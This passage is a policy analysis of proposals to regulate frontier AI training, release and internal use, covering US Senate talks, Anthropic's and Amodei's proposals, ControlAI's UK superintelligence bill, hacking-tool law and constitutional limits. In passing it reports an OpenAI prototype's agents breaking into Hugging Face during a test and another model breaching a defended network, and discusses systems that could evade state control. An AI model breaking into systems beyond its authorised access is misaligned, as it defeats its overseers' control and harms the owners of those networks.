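The federal bills that American senators discussed in autumn 2026 would have left many of these gaps open, because their main sanction was to block a model's release. Other proposals would restrict training itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to be able to stop a training run, and the British campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill that would punish some training with up to life imprisonment.

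### Blocking a release

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the most senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a bill on the gravest risks from AI. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping somebody design a biological weapon.

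Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test companies' products. The negotiators had not published a text. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they were still arguing about who would run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

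A duty to design safely could cover training, since developers make many design decisions before or during a training run. But a power to block release would not restrict a company that does not plan to release its model. OpenAI, for example, did not plan to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Whether the duty of care would have applied to that prototype would probably have depended on how the bill defined a product.

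Thune thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead in AI. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, so he was unlikely to sign a bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies had a responsibility to make their own products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). David Sacks, the Trump adviser who objects to low compute thresholds, told CBS News that the public alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell then announced her own framework, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

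In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft that Anthropic had written for Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. The draft put a framework that Anthropic had published in June into legal language. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that AI was advancing too fast for governments to rely on companies describing their own safety practices.

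Sacks said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Advocates of stricter rules complained that Anthropic was retreating from its public positions. Amodei answered them in a December post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated into Chinese. He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that Anthropic never meant it as a complete bill. He conceded that the part overriding state laws was too broad and that he had not read the draft himself.

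Amodei also defended making the government justify a block, for instance to a court. He argued that an agency with complete discretion, though it sounds stricter, may end up approving more than one that has to explain its decisions, because nothing forces it to work carefully. This is plausible, though he gave no example. It also matters whether the company can proceed while the court decides. Delaying a release until the ruling costs the company money but protects the public. If a training run continues in the meantime, however, the model may already have the dangerous capability when the court rules. A power to stop training would therefore need something like the American emergency power over biological agents, under which officials can seize the material first and justify the seizure at a hearing afterwards.

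### How close the harm must be

A law that lets the government act to prevent a catastrophe must also specify how likely and how imminent the catastrophe has to be. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, an unreleased model had a 1% chance of being stolen and used in an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The government could act if Anthropic's $1 billion limit applied to the damage the model could do, but not if it applied to the expected damage, which is $100 million.

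If the government also had to show that the danger was imminent, judges would face much the same problem as in the law of attempt. A model about to be released is further from causing harm than the would-be robber in *Campbell* was when the police arrested him outside the post office, because someone still has to obtain access, get past the safeguards, choose a victim and carry out the attack. A court that read "imminent" as strictly as the Court of Appeal read "attempt" in that case might never let the government block a release, and would certainly not let it stop a training run.

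Criminal law has good reasons for that strictness. A man outside a post office can still go home, and how far he has gone is evidence of whether he meant to go through with the crime. Neither reason applies to the generalist. It has no planned attack to abandon, and the time that passes before somebody misuses its model is not evidence of its intentions. It also risks a delay rather than a prison sentence. The judges in *Rizzo* praised the arrest even though they reversed the conviction, and an order to hold back a model is more like the arrest.

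A better test would be whether the authorities will have another chance to prevent the harm. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the last chance comes before publication, even if the first attack is a year away. If the company instead sells access through its own service, it can withdraw the model later. The authorities can normally still act after a training run ends, unless the model is likely to cause an accident during the run or a thief is likely to copy the weights as soon as they exist.

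### Amodei's proposals for training and internal use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law that would apply before release. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices, but now need more time to make them.

He would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to publicly report serious incidents involving the model. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases, training and internal use that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public", provided it followed a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026) quotes these principles at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the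 Frontier, Part 2*.

The assessment at the start of training is probably the most useful of these requirements for models like OpenAI's prototype. It would make a company decide how to isolate a run before the first agent starts work, whether or not the company intends to sell the result. The assessment could misjudge the model's future capabilities, which are hard to forecast. A decision to block a run before it starts could be wrong for the same reason, so the government would usually have a stronger case for acting on poor security or a badly isolated network, which inspectors can examine on the first day.

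Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Evidently a leading developer thought it had precautions to finish before training began, and a law that applied only from release could not have required it to finish them by then.

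*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. This would in effect ban the most advanced training unless a company earned an exemption.

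### The waiting period

Amodei's remaining proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He notes that companies have long used AI for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data, and he does not want to ban that. He worries about a model that builds its successor, which builds the next, without people understanding what is happening. To prevent this, he would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

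This rule covers internal use. The waiting period would not stop a developer from training the model, or even selling it, during those 90 days. It affects training indirectly, by slowing the design of the next model.

A simplified example shows how much longer. Suppose that designing the next model takes 360 days at a company's present speed, and that its newest model would double that speed. With no wait, the work takes 180 days. With a 90-day wait, the company gets through 90 days' worth of work at the old speed and then does the remaining 270 days' worth in 135 days. The total is 225 days, so a 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days. In general, if the wait is *W* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast, the delay is

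*W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

The same wait would delay research by 15 days if the new model made research only 20% faster, and by 72 days if it made research five times as fast. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI takes over more of the work.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. Lifland, who works there, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities",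 so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. This is longer than the one day it held back Mythos Preview, but the wait applies only to research on improving models. Lifland estimates that observing the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

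The six-week delay in pre-training achieves far less by this measure. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's research continues during the delay, so it should have better methods for the run by January. Such a delay can still be worthwhile. Anthropic wants to use the six weeks to protect the weights, and if it succeeds, the main benefit will be a lower risk of theft.

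### Limiting research computing

Lifland supports letting the government block training because he thinks it would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he expects officials and companies to argue over every case, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well, and even a defined procedure would still require judgment.

His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A capability gate, which blocks models above a certain capability unless their safeguards have improved, requires someone to judge both the capability and the safeguards. To enforce a cap, an authority mainly has to measure how much computing power goes to research, as in the logging scheme that Dean and Larsen propose. A cap would also slow progress before anyone knew which model was going to be dangerous.

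A cap is a poor way to make a particular model safer, though. A company could stay below it and still leave its model's weights on a badly protected server. A cap would also restrict research on harmless models and possibly research on safety. To exempt that research, the authority would have to tell it apart from other work, and the disputes about judgment would return. People who mainly fear theft and accidents have more reason to prefer duties on security and testing, while those who think the whole field is moving too fast have more reason to prefer a cap.

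### Who could afford the rules

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He argues that assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a company selling one family of models can absorb but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had made a similar complaint in September, but he thought "capture" was the wrong word for rules that big companies had devised themselves.

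Amodei replied that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics misapply the idea to AI. He wrote that he had read economic theory on the subject in 2024 while trying to negotiate a compromise on SB 1047. His motives are hard for an outsider to judge, but the effect of the rules on small companies is easier to estimate and depends mostly on whom the rules cover.

Suppose the fixed costs are $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. If the duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as California's heaviest duties do, no company would pay more than 4% of its revenue. Congress could also copy California's rule that a company tuning somebody else's model does not count the computing used to train the original. Those two limits would exempt most of the businesses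 that Sacks has in mind.

They would also exempt anyone who fine-tunes a published model, and that person may be able to make it dangerous cheaply. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. No single rule can fully satisfy both Sacks and these advocates. A sensible compromise would keep the expensive duties for large developers and give small developers an inexpensive one, such as running a public benchmark.

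Sacks also told the companies in September that they did not need anybody's permission to slow down, according to Saunders. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, and Amodei argues that only a legal requirement can make every company comply. That argument is strongest for precautions that take a lot of time or computing, and weak for something like a written risk assessment, which a company could do without falling behind.

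### Competition with China

A law that binds all American companies still does not bind Chinese ones. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop AI development, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks America can slow down if it also restricts chip exports, and he wants to negotiate with China on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, although he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

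Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead over China. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress and that the lead is much shorter than that, so a domestic law cannot be enough. His group would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

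The strength of the China objection depends on the duty imposed. If America were six months ahead, a waiting period that delayed its developers by five months would use up most of the lead, assuming that Chinese developers did not wait and that export controls did not slow them down. Requiring a notice or a risk assessment would cause almost no delay. A duty to protect the weights would help preserve the lead, since a Chinese company or spy agency that stole an American model would catch up at once. The objection is therefore a serious one against long delays and bans, but it supports security rules that apply during training.

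### A British draft that would make training a crime

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the strictest of these proposals. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft's stated purpose is to prevent anyone in the country from developing such a system, to restrict the steps that lead to one, and to work towards an international ban.

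The definition gives a reason to act before deployment. The state enforces its laws through the police and, in the last resort, the army. If a system can defeat both, the state can't count on switching it off once somebody is using it, so the last reliable chance to intervene is while people are still building it. The same reasoning justifies punishing people for possessing smallpox, although nobody has yet built a superintelligence and some people doubt that anyone will soon.

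Clause 7 would make it an offence to develop, or help develop, a superintelligence, either intentionally or with "reckless disregard" to the risk of doing so. It would cover early steps of almost any kind, as the British offence of preparing for terrorism does, but would not require an intention to hurt anybody. A person accused of intentional development could not defend themselves by showing that they hoped to cure diseases, had followed an industry safety code, or did the work as part of other research.

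The clause also treats some narrower work as helping to develop superintelligence, including work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". Clause 5 lists four such skills, one of which is breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction. The defender sets out to build that skill, so it would seem to be guilty of intentional development. Its good purpose would not be a defence, though it might reduce the sentence.

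The generalist would have to worry about clause 8, which defines reckless disregard. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the work could produce or assist a superintelligence. It must also show that the accused either proceeded when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have, or failed to give the risk "due consideration" when such a person would have. Someone who never thought about the risk could be convicted on the second ground, so the offence is closer to negligence than to recklessness in the usual sense.

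The draft makes the first part easy to prove, because courts must presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The training of Mythos Preview might well have met that test, since the model was much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. The case would then depend on what a reasonable developer would have done, and the court would have to consider how foreseeable the risk was, what precautions the company took and whether it ignored warnings or test results. Precautions meant only to manage a superintelligence after it is built would not count.

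Deployment is a separate offence under clause 9, which covers anyone who intentionally deploys or operates a superintelligence. A company could be guilty of the development offence under clause 7 without ever running the finished system, so the draft clearly regulates training separately from deployment. Oddly, recklessness is enough for development but not for deployment. Somebody who carelessly deployed another company's superintelligence, without realising what it was, would apparently not be guilty under clause 9.

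### Precautions and automated research

Clause 13 is more like ordinary regulation. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions to stop models from getting much better at the precursor skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training, and manage other abilities likely to improve the forbidden skills indirectly. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers each precaution addressed and why it would work, and then review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on a developer would have to be proportionate to the risk.

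Moonshot's experience with filtering suggests that these precautions would probably work better against biological weapons than against hacking, because ordinary programming ability indirectly improves hacking.

A developer that broke these rules without a reasonable excuse would face only a fine for the breach itself, but the breach would also count as evidence in a prosecution for reckless development. If it was connected with the risk, it would be enough to prove that the developer had not acted reasonably, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Failing to filter data properly could therefore help convict a company of one of the draft's most serious crimes. The draft also needs correcting, because clause 20 attaches the fine to an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

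Clause 14 would make it an offence to work intentionally towards AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. Amodei would let a company use its new model for research after two or three months, with or without such approvals. ControlAI would allow it from the first day, but only if people gave those approvals.

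Human approval is a reasonable place to draw the line, since the fear is that people will stop understanding how the next model works. But an engineer could approve a plan without reading it. Under the draft's definition of the precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, and the draft would be stronger if the same rule applied to approval.

### Penalties, and the limits of a British ban

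Under clause 17, individuals convicted of developing or deploying a superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, plus daily fines if they carried on. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research. When sentencing, the court would have to consider how senior the offender was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover.

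A court would also have to confiscate and destroy the model's weights, including all copies and partly trained versions, unless investigators needed them. Unlike a prison sentence, this addresses the danger that the model would still pose after a conviction. But the order would also cover the training data, software and hardware used in the work. The clause has no exception for innocent owners, so if a developer had rented its chips, the court might have to destroy someone else's data centre.

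Such heavy penalties would give a company a strong reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its own models. Clause 23 is meant to prevent this by requiring the government to set up a scheme for people who report accidental results, provided they took the prescribed precautions. An individual charged with an offence also has a defence, but few engineers at a frontier company could prove all three of its elements: that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

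Clause 29 would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop work for up to six months if a model's precursor skills were approaching a level that threatened national security. The order could be renewed. The power would apply even if the developer had broken no rule, but the Home Secretary would have to consider whether something less drastic would be enough. This power would suit the generalist's position much better than a criminal charge, because officials could act on a worrying test result without proving recklessness.

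Amodei's objections to a pause would also apply to this draft, as would the objection about China. Under clause 38, nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, so the draft would not cover a model that an American company designed and trained in America. It could apply to a training run on chips abroad if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain, which might include projects that Google DeepMind manages from London. A company could avoid the law by moving that work abroad. Clause 32 would therefore oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, but the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not any other country had agreed to a ban.

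## Overbreadth, and the case for regulating only release and use

Under ControlAI's draft, a company that trains a model to find flaws in its customers' networks could face the same maximum sentence as one that plans to attack them. Lawyers call a rule overbroad if it covers a lot of conduct that doesn't pose the danger used to justify the rule.

Overbreadth is different from vagueness and from excessive punishment. A ban on every training run above 10^23 operations would be clear but would cover many harmless models. A ban on "irresponsible" training might cover only dangerous runs if judges applied it well, but engineers could not tell in advance what it allowed. A law that jailed executives for ten years for filing a form late would be clear and might cover exactly the right people, but would punish them too harshly. The three faults make each other worse, because people who are unsure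 whether a rule covers them tend to avoid more than it forbids, and they avoid still more if the penalty is severe.

### Banning tools by purpose or by likely use

A legislature that wanted to ban models for breaking into networks could define them by their purpose, their likely use or their capability. The British offence on image generators uses purpose, and a similar offence for hacking models would convict only the attacker. Nearly all its mistakes would be failures to convict people it should, such as someone who tuned a hacking model and published it just to see what happened.

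Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, added by the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, takes likely use into account. It creates three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years. The first is making, adapting or supplying an article, intending it to be used for a computer crime such as breaking into a system. The second is supplying or offering to supply an article, believing it is likely to be used for such a crime. The third is obtaining an article to commit a computer crime or to supply it for one. An article can be a program or electronic data, so a model's weights could probably count as one.

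British law on hacking tools already treats release more strictly than creation. Under section 3A, believing that a tool is likely to be used in a crime is enough to convict someone who supplies it, but not someone who makes it. A developer that keeps its model to itself therefore commits no offence under that section merely by expecting that criminals would use it if they could.

The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to look at what the tool does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending a tool to a vetted list of security professionals differs from posting it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the developer made the tool solely for crime and whether many people use it legitimately. Suspicion that somebody will misuse it is not enough, and possession alone is not an offence.

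Security researchers still object to the section. Rapid7 (2021), a security firm, complained that the section endangers open-source testing tools and the sharing of proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real. ITPro's *CMA amendments have "chilling effect" on security research* quotes a warning from Hutty, of the London Internet Exchange, that cautious owners of websites offering such tools might close them to avoid prosecution. The wording ITPro quotes was broader than the current section because it applied the test of likely use to makers as well as suppliers. But the worry has lasted, and NCC Group's *Now is the Time to CyberUp* says the Act puts even the company's own exploit developers at risk of jail.

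Some of the wider campaign against the Act is about a different offence. The University of Birmingham's *UK cyber security legislation crying out for reform new report finds* complains that the ban on unauthorised access stops professionals from investigating criminals' systems. The warnings about section 3A are also more about what cautious people might do than what prosecutors have done. Lewys Martin, whose section 3A conviction appears in the prosecutors' guidance, had attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. His case is only partly reassuring, because a researcher who decides not to publish a tool leaves no record.

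"Likely" is also hard to apply to a product with many users. Suppose 10 million people use the generalist's model and one in 100,000 tries to break into somebody else's network with it. That makes 100 attackers, so somebody will almost certainly use the model for a crime. If the test is whether any user is likely to commit a crime, the law covers every popular general-purpose model and every web browser, but it covers almost none of them if the test is what people typically do with the product. The prosecutors' questions suggest that typical use is the test, which is better for the generalist but would also exempt a product that enabled a few enormous crimes.

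### Banning tools by capability

The rules in ControlAI's draft depend mainly on what a model can do. Its list of "precursor skills" includes breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, developing high-risk technology and acquiring money. A model counts as able to acquire money if, without meaningful human direction, it can obtain enough assets, credit or revenue to pay for things like services or staff. A model that could run a profitable online shop would seem to qualify, so a company that deliberately improved that ability could be guilty of helping to develop a superintelligence.

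ControlAI could reply that the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, not hacking or fraud. Whether a rule is overbroad depends on the danger it is supposed to prevent. If better hacking skills bring superintelligence closer, the defender's training run does so as much as the attacker's, whatever the defender intends. But the reply works only if each small improvement in a listed skill adds appreciably to that danger, which is much harder to believe of the shopkeeping model than of one that can defeat a country's cyber defences.

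The table compares the results for the four developers. The first column assumes it is an offence to make or possess a model for breaking into networks without permission, and the tuner is acting out of curiosity.

| Developer | By purpose | By likely use (section 3A) | By capability (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Guilty | Guilty of making the model, because it intends a crime | Guilty |
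| Defender | Not guilty | Not guilty of making it; at some risk if it posts the model openly | Guilty, despite its purpose |
| Generalist | Not guilty, even with poor security | Not guilty of making it; at some risk on release | Depends on what a reasonable developer would have done |
| Tuner | Not guilty, even after publishing the model | Not guilty of making it; probably guilty of publishing it if they expect crimes | Guilty if the tuning was designed to improve the skill |

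A rule worded in terms of capability might not cover someone who only fine-tunes a published model to remove its refusals, because the model already had the capability. That person may do more harm than someone who slightly improves a model and keeps it private.

None of the three wordings makes anybody lock up the weights, so a law against theft and accidents has to regulate precautions instead.

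### The case for leaving training alone

Opponents of duties on training would regulate only release and use. They can find support in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. The three researchers therefore want defences beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and disruption, the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

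Restricting one company's training run achieves little if anyone can soon obtain a dangerous model, but this does not rule out duties on training. Kapoor and colleagues favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A duty to protect model weights could give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems.

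The case for regulating only release and use also relies on dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attack and defence. Hospital staff can use a hacking model to find a security hole before a criminal does. A ban would take the ability away from people who obey the law and leave it with those who don't. This is a very good argument against a ban but a poor one against security duties, because a defender can still find flaws with a model kept on an isolated, well-guarded network, while a thief would use it only to attack. The argument is also weaker in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a company can often install a software fix within days.

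### Whether harm depends on use

Advocates of use-based rules can also point out that a model in storage hurts nobody. As Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* notes, criminal law has traditionally held the person operating a technology responsible for what happens. The maker of a crowbar, for example, is not held responsible for a burglary committed with it.

That principle does not fit an accident in which nobody meant to use the thing against anyone. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security describes, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Their owner had been warned repeatedly, and in about 30 earlier incidents the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other animals. A jury convicted her of crimes including involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder, and the appeals over the murder conviction concerned how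 much she had to know about the danger. She was at fault for taking dangerous animals into a shared building without proper control, even though she had not set them on anybody. OpenAI's agents likewise reached Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had given the prototype to any customer.

Prosecutors can't count on winning such cases against developers. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company. These cases suggest that written duties are a better way to make developers take precautions than the threat of prosecution after somebody dies.

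Rules on use also tend not to reach the supplier. Just Security compares Backpage, a website whose staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to get them past its own rules, with FedEx, which kept carrying parcels for online pharmacies after official warnings. Several Backpage executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, but the US government dropped its case against FedEx four days into its trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, which made it hard to show that it wanted the crimes to succeed. A company selling a general-purpose model is in a similar position, so a law that punished only criminal use would usually reach just the user, who may be anonymous or abroad.

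Published weights make the problem worse. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that people can copy and distribute weights at will, so nobody can recall them once they are public. Rules on use then depend on catching each offender separately, which is too late if the crime is an attack with a biological weapon.

This supports regulating release, because a regulator can review a model before the developer publishes it. On its own, it supports regulating training only because weights can be stolen. A thief can publish weights that the developer had decided to keep private, and no rule on release can prevent that.

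### Research and small developers

Rules on training could also discourage useful research. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave to study how to detect misbehavior, and testers tune models to find out how dangerous the models could become. A capability ban would make some of this work criminal. The complaints about section 3A suggest that even a law aimed at criminals can worry honest researchers if a key word is unclear and the penalty is prison.

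Some duties deter research much more than others. A university group that never comes near a compute threshold can ignore a duty to give notice of large training runs. Isolating dangerous experiments takes time and money, but researchers can still do them. The objection that regulation deters research is therefore serious for offences defined by capability and fairly minor for duties of notice and security.

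David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs for small developers has a similar answer. An exemption for companies with little revenue should cover paperwork and outside audits, but not the basic duty to protect a model they know is dangerous. The law could waive even that duty for a model no more dangerous than one anybody can download.

### Free speech in American law

An American law on AI development also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher consider in detail a licensing system for training and releasing models, and a policy of classifying some AI research as secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, presents their analysis as a starting point.

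Courts have not settled whether software is speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher challenged a rule that required a licence for his encryption program. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that the program was speech. The appeals court then distinguished code that people read from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, whose billions of numbers nobody reads. An opponent could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can neatly separate what it does from what it expresses.

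If Mark and Scher are right, restricting a computation is easier than restricting a paper that explains how to perform it. Courts presume that an order stopping publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test Mark and Scher take from the case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

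The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear research is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government.

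An attempt to classify AI research in the same way would be open to challenge. The government could show exactly how destructive the hydrogen bomb was. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The accidents of 2026 give the government more evidence, but a break-in at Hugging Face is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. Most papers on training methods would also be as useful for building a better spreadsheet assistant as for building a dangerous model.

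A licensing system has better prospects. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, the applicant can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think licences for AI could meet these conditions. They also think a content-neutral licensing rule, one that does not depend on what anybody says, might not need to meet all four.

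Some safety tests depend on the content of what a model writes, such as a test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, restricting neither much more speech nor much less than the interest requires. Overbreadth would then be a constitutional problem as well as a policy flaw. The Supreme Court has said that "narrowly tailored" does not mean "perfectly tailored", which leaves a regulator some room for error.

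The government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed it to stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two groups on its terrorist list. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would support restrictions meant to keep terrorists from obtaining biological weapons, but that some judges would find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. Lower courts have also upheld rules that regulate software based on what it does, including restrictions on computer files for 3D-printed guns.

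### Limits on American agencies

A president could not simply tell an existing agency to license training runs. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great political or economic importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Mark and Scher find no agency with the necessary authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, can set voluntary standards but not enforce them.

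Even with a new statute, an agency would normally have to follow a slow procedure. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. That adds up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and about 217 days later the British test began in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better defended network. A rule written for the first model would barely have taken effect in time for the second. Sending companies a standard questionnaire would require a separate approval, and the steps that Mark and Scher list for that add up to 268 days.

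They want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. That would be faster, but it would make overbreadth more likely, because universities and small companies could no longer use comments to tell the agency that a draft covers harmless work. Congress could instead let the agency change numbers, such as a compute threshold, quickly and within fixed limits, and keep the full procedure for new kinds of duties. In an emergency, the agency could issue a rule at once and take comments afterwards.

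The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. The Supreme Court held in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI company that already had a licence could probably demand a hearing before losing it. In urgent cases the government can act before holding a hearing, as Chicago did when it seized the rotten food at issue in a 1908 lawsuit.

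### Which duties are safest

A duty to secure weights and isolate training runs is the safest rule, constitutionally and as policy. It applies regardless of the model's outputs or the developer's views, and it leaves the company free to train and publish. If a judge decided that the duty affected speech, it would probably count as content-neutral, and the government would then need to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. Developers of defensive models and general-purpose models can both comply without giving up anything their customers want.

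A notice requirement is nearly as safe, particularly if the developer files only plain facts such as the size of the run and the location of the weights. A company has more reason to object if the law makes it publish opinions about whether its product might cause a catastrophe. Testing duties carry a little more risk because some tests examine what a model says. A licence to train needs the four safeguards. A general ban on publishing AI research would probably fail.

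The order is nearly the same if the rules are ranked by the harm they do when they cover harmless models. A security rule that covers 50 harmless models costs their owners money, while banning those models deprives everyone of them.

### Ways to narrow a rule

The simplest remedy for an overbroad ban is to exempt research and defence. ControlAI's draft has no such exemption for its main offences, though the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions in the regulations went no further than necessary. It is hard to decide who should qualify for an exemption. Attackers will claim a defensive purpose if that is all the law requires, but an exemption limited to registered laboratories would leave out independent researchers who find flaws. Anyone exempt from the ban should still have to secure their models, because a model stolen from a university is as dangerous as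 one stolen from a company.

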